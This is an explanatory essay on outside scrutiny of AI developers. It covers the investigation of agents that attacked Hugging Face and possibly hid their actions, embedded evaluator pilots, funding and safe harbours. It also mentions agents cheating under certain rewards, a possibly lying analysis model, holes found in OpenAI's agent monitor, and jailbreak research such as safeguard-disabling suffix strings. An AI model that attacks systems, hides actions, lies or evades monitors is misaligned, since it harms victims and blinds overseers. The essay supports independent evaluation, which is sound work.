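After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outside researchers examine records of the agents' behaviour and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, also a non-profit. On 29 July, they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including what the agents had done, how they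 had reasoned and whether they had hidden their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour.

The agreement excluded some of the most important questions for standards writers: how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and remedies were adequate. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication or check its claims.

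OpenAI first planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way could make the agents look more intent on attacking than they were. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen because an agent had used the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to trace them to their authors. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

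The independent researchers still depended on OpenAI for what they could examine. They spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers, but could not search the company's systems directly or query the internal model behind most of the attack. They took no payment, though OpenAI covered about $400,000 in computing costs.

They needed that much because there was too much to read. A million tokens are roughly 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. If each of the 1,300 transcripts had been only that long, one person working full-time would have needed about 32 years to read them. The investigators therefore used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the records. About 5% of the attacking agents had run on the same model. The investigators caught several errors in its analysis, expected to have missed others and could not rule out that it had lied to them.

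OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note this in the text. One redaction concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the internal model. This may well be a trade secret, but another developer would need to know it to avoid the same problem. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the investigators said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

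The report provides strong evidence about what the agents did, partly because its authors went back for better data, but much less about why OpenAI failed to prevent the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a broader approach that METR urged the day before the investigators reached their agreement with OpenAI. Companies would log incidents systematically, and independent researchers would ideally investigate the most serious ones or at least review the investigation.

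### The International AI Safety Report

Researchers do not need a company's permission to summarise published evidence. At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, governments commissioned a report on the state of the science and asked Bengio to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024. The first full report, with 96 contributing experts, followed in January 2025, and the second, with more than 100, came out in February 2026.

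Independent experts write the text. A panel nominated by about 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD comments on drafts, but the writers have full discretion over the content. Their mandate is to describe general-purpose AI, its risks and ways to reduce them, not to recommend policies. The British government provides the secretariat.

Where the experts disagree, the report generally describes the range of opinion. For example, the 2025 edition states that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others consider it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This is honest, but it gives little help to a committee that has to set a threshold, and it doesn't show how many experts hold each view. Bengio has publicly warned of catastrophic risks from AI, so a reader might suspect that the summary leans his way. The large writing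 group and the panel's comments reduce the risk of such bias.

Keeping the report current has been harder. The writers finished the 2025 edition on 5 December 2024, and about two weeks later OpenAI announced much better test results with its o3 model. Bengio added a note about the results to the front of the report. Later in 2025 the team published two short updates between the annual editions. The United States commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final version, as Time magazine reported.

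A standards committee can use such a report to decide which subjects are mature enough to standardise. But the writers rely mainly on published research, so they cannot cover what developers keep private.

### The pledges to embed evaluators

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, with access like an employee's. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that on 22 September OpenAI published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, one of which gives developers time to fix problems before publication.

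Reuters reports, citing two people familiar with the private negotiations, that as recently as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports. More than 200 researchers had by then signed a letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

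On 15 October Anthropic announced its agreement with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, which includes the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The highest tier, which so far includes only METR, adds employee-like access.

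On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo is studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will examine whether OpenAI's tests after training are good enough. The table compares two of these pilots with Anthropic's arrangements.

| Evaluator | Scale | Access | Publication |
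|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No approval needed; narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Limited to that review | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Agreed models, periods and questions | Own conclusions; OpenAI can withhold supporting evidence |
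| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Own report, with redactions; no results on internal-only models |

METR will carry out two assessments at OpenAI. It can decide what to investigate in the first, which looks for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed, but the scope of the second was still under discussion, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). Goodfire, which builds tools for studying what happens inside a model, will do useful research, but it hardly counts as independent assessment because Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

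OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answers that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks highly of the assessors and welcomes the pilots but finds that they fall short of the promise.

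The new agreements have produced little public evidence so far. Transluce's pilot has just begun. METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report in October and November, but it had reviewed Anthropic's earlier reports without being embedded. The most concrete result from inside OpenAI this autumn came from a separate exercise. One person from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking the company's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

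### Money and the choice of witnesses

An evaluator that depends on developers' fees may hesitate to publish unfavourable findings about a customer. METR avoids this by refusing payment for its evaluations, although it accepts free access and computation. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it can withstand losing a company's goodwill better than most evaluators can. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either. Not every small group can raise that much from donors, so a rule against all fees would leave the work to a few organisations. A reasonable alternative would be a common fund that developers pay into without choosing who receives the money.

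Even a well-funded evaluator depends on AI developers to invite it back. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. A regulator with the power to demand access could remove most of this pressure, but neither Britain's AI Security Institute nor METR has that power.

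Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves the members of some research teams and can choose which employees they speak to. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Screening researchers for security and conflicts of interest is ordinary practice, provided that the company does not reject people for being critical. Choosing which employees they interview is more serious, because an employee who noticed a problem may not be on the approved list. Employees who are not on OpenAI's list can still contact Apollo, but Apollo must then involve the company before any substantive conversation.

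Some terms limit the damage from such controls. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable, Infobae reports. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions, so readers can at least judge how much confidence the findings deserve. It can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its unredacted findings. Transluce plans to describe its conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the minimum conditions evaluators need. ISO had no part in AEF-1, but a formal committee could adopt something similar fairly quickly, because the standard covers contracts and disclosure and does not depend on the current generation of models.

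### Why companies limit access

Developers worry that an evaluator could carry a training method to a competitor, perhaps without meaning to. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having their employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at a rival at the same time. Secrets could also be stolen from an evaluator, and one that holds secrets from several developers would be an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest levels most METR staff do not see the information.

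These are good reasons to keep weights and training code on the developer's own computers, but weaker reasons to control what evaluators conclude, since a report can describe a danger without revealing how to build the model. Anthropic's agreement with METR suggests that a company can allow much more access than OpenAI does and still protect its customers' data and its model's architecture. But the agreement is only weeks old, and a leak could still show that tighter limits were justified.

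Deciding what a developer may redact is hardest when the information concerns training. If a certain kind of reward teaches agents to cheat, outsiders need to know, but the developer may consider it a commercial secret. A court or regulator could review such redactions confidentially. Under the present agreements, the developer usually makes the final decision, and the evaluator can only state publicly that information has been withheld.

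Hardly anyone has measured how much influence outside researchers have. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but its researchers also changed the criteria. Disclosing information is not the same as giving outside researchers access. Counting how often a developer changed, delayed or cancelled a release after an outside finding would be more informative. Developers could publish those figures without revealing technical secrets.

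### Researchers without an invitation

Most researchers never work inside a company such as Anthropic, so they test models through ordinary accounts, whose terms often forbid the prompts that a safety test requires. In late 2023, Midjourney suspended the artist Reid Southen's account after he got its image generator to produce close copies of film stills.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two kinds of protection for researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour protects their accounts from suspension, which is harder to arrange because a researcher who asks a model how to make a poison looks much like someone who intends to use it. The paper suggests that trusted outsiders, such as universities, vet researchers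 in advance, and that companies give suspended users reasons and a way to appeal.

More than 300 people signed an open letter in support, and developers met some of its requests. OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to academic research on model safety. Several companies have also paid people to find ways around their safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 programme on biological risks offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got past the safeguards on all its test questions, but participants had to keep their findings confidential. Such programmes help a company repair its model, but they do little for a hospital that wants to know how well the safeguards work.

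The EU's Code goes further. Its signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators who receive free access after a model's release, provided that the evaluators avoid harm and follow the company's disclosure procedure. The company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. The promise covers only the evaluators a company accepts, so a student with an ordinary account is still unprotected. American law does not help much either. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for this kind of research, partly because it thought the main obstacles were account bans and terms of service rather than copyright law.

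A year after the safe-harbour proposal, Longpre and colleagues' *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) turned to what researchers should do with the flaws they find. In software security, researchers usually warn the manufacturer first and publish after an agreed period. AI researchers have sometimes done the same. In 2023 a team that included Google DeepMind researchers found that ChatGPT, when told to repeat one word forever, eventually printed pieces of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

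That worked because one company was responsible, but other flaws affect many models at once. Also in 2023, researchers used open models to develop strings of nonsense text that switched off safeguards, and the same strings often worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude. The 2025 paper therefore recommends a standard form for reporting flaws, a disclosure programme with legal protection at every developer, and a coordination centre that would pass each report to everyone affected.

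The Frontier Model Forum already lets its members exchange such warnings, but a centre would also serve outside researchers, smaller developers and companies that build products on the models. It would need strict security because its files would contain working attacks. It would also have to treat open-weight models differently. A company that runs its model on its own servers can fix it within the 90 days, but copies of an open model on other people's computers may never get the fix, so publishing the details would leave their users exposed.
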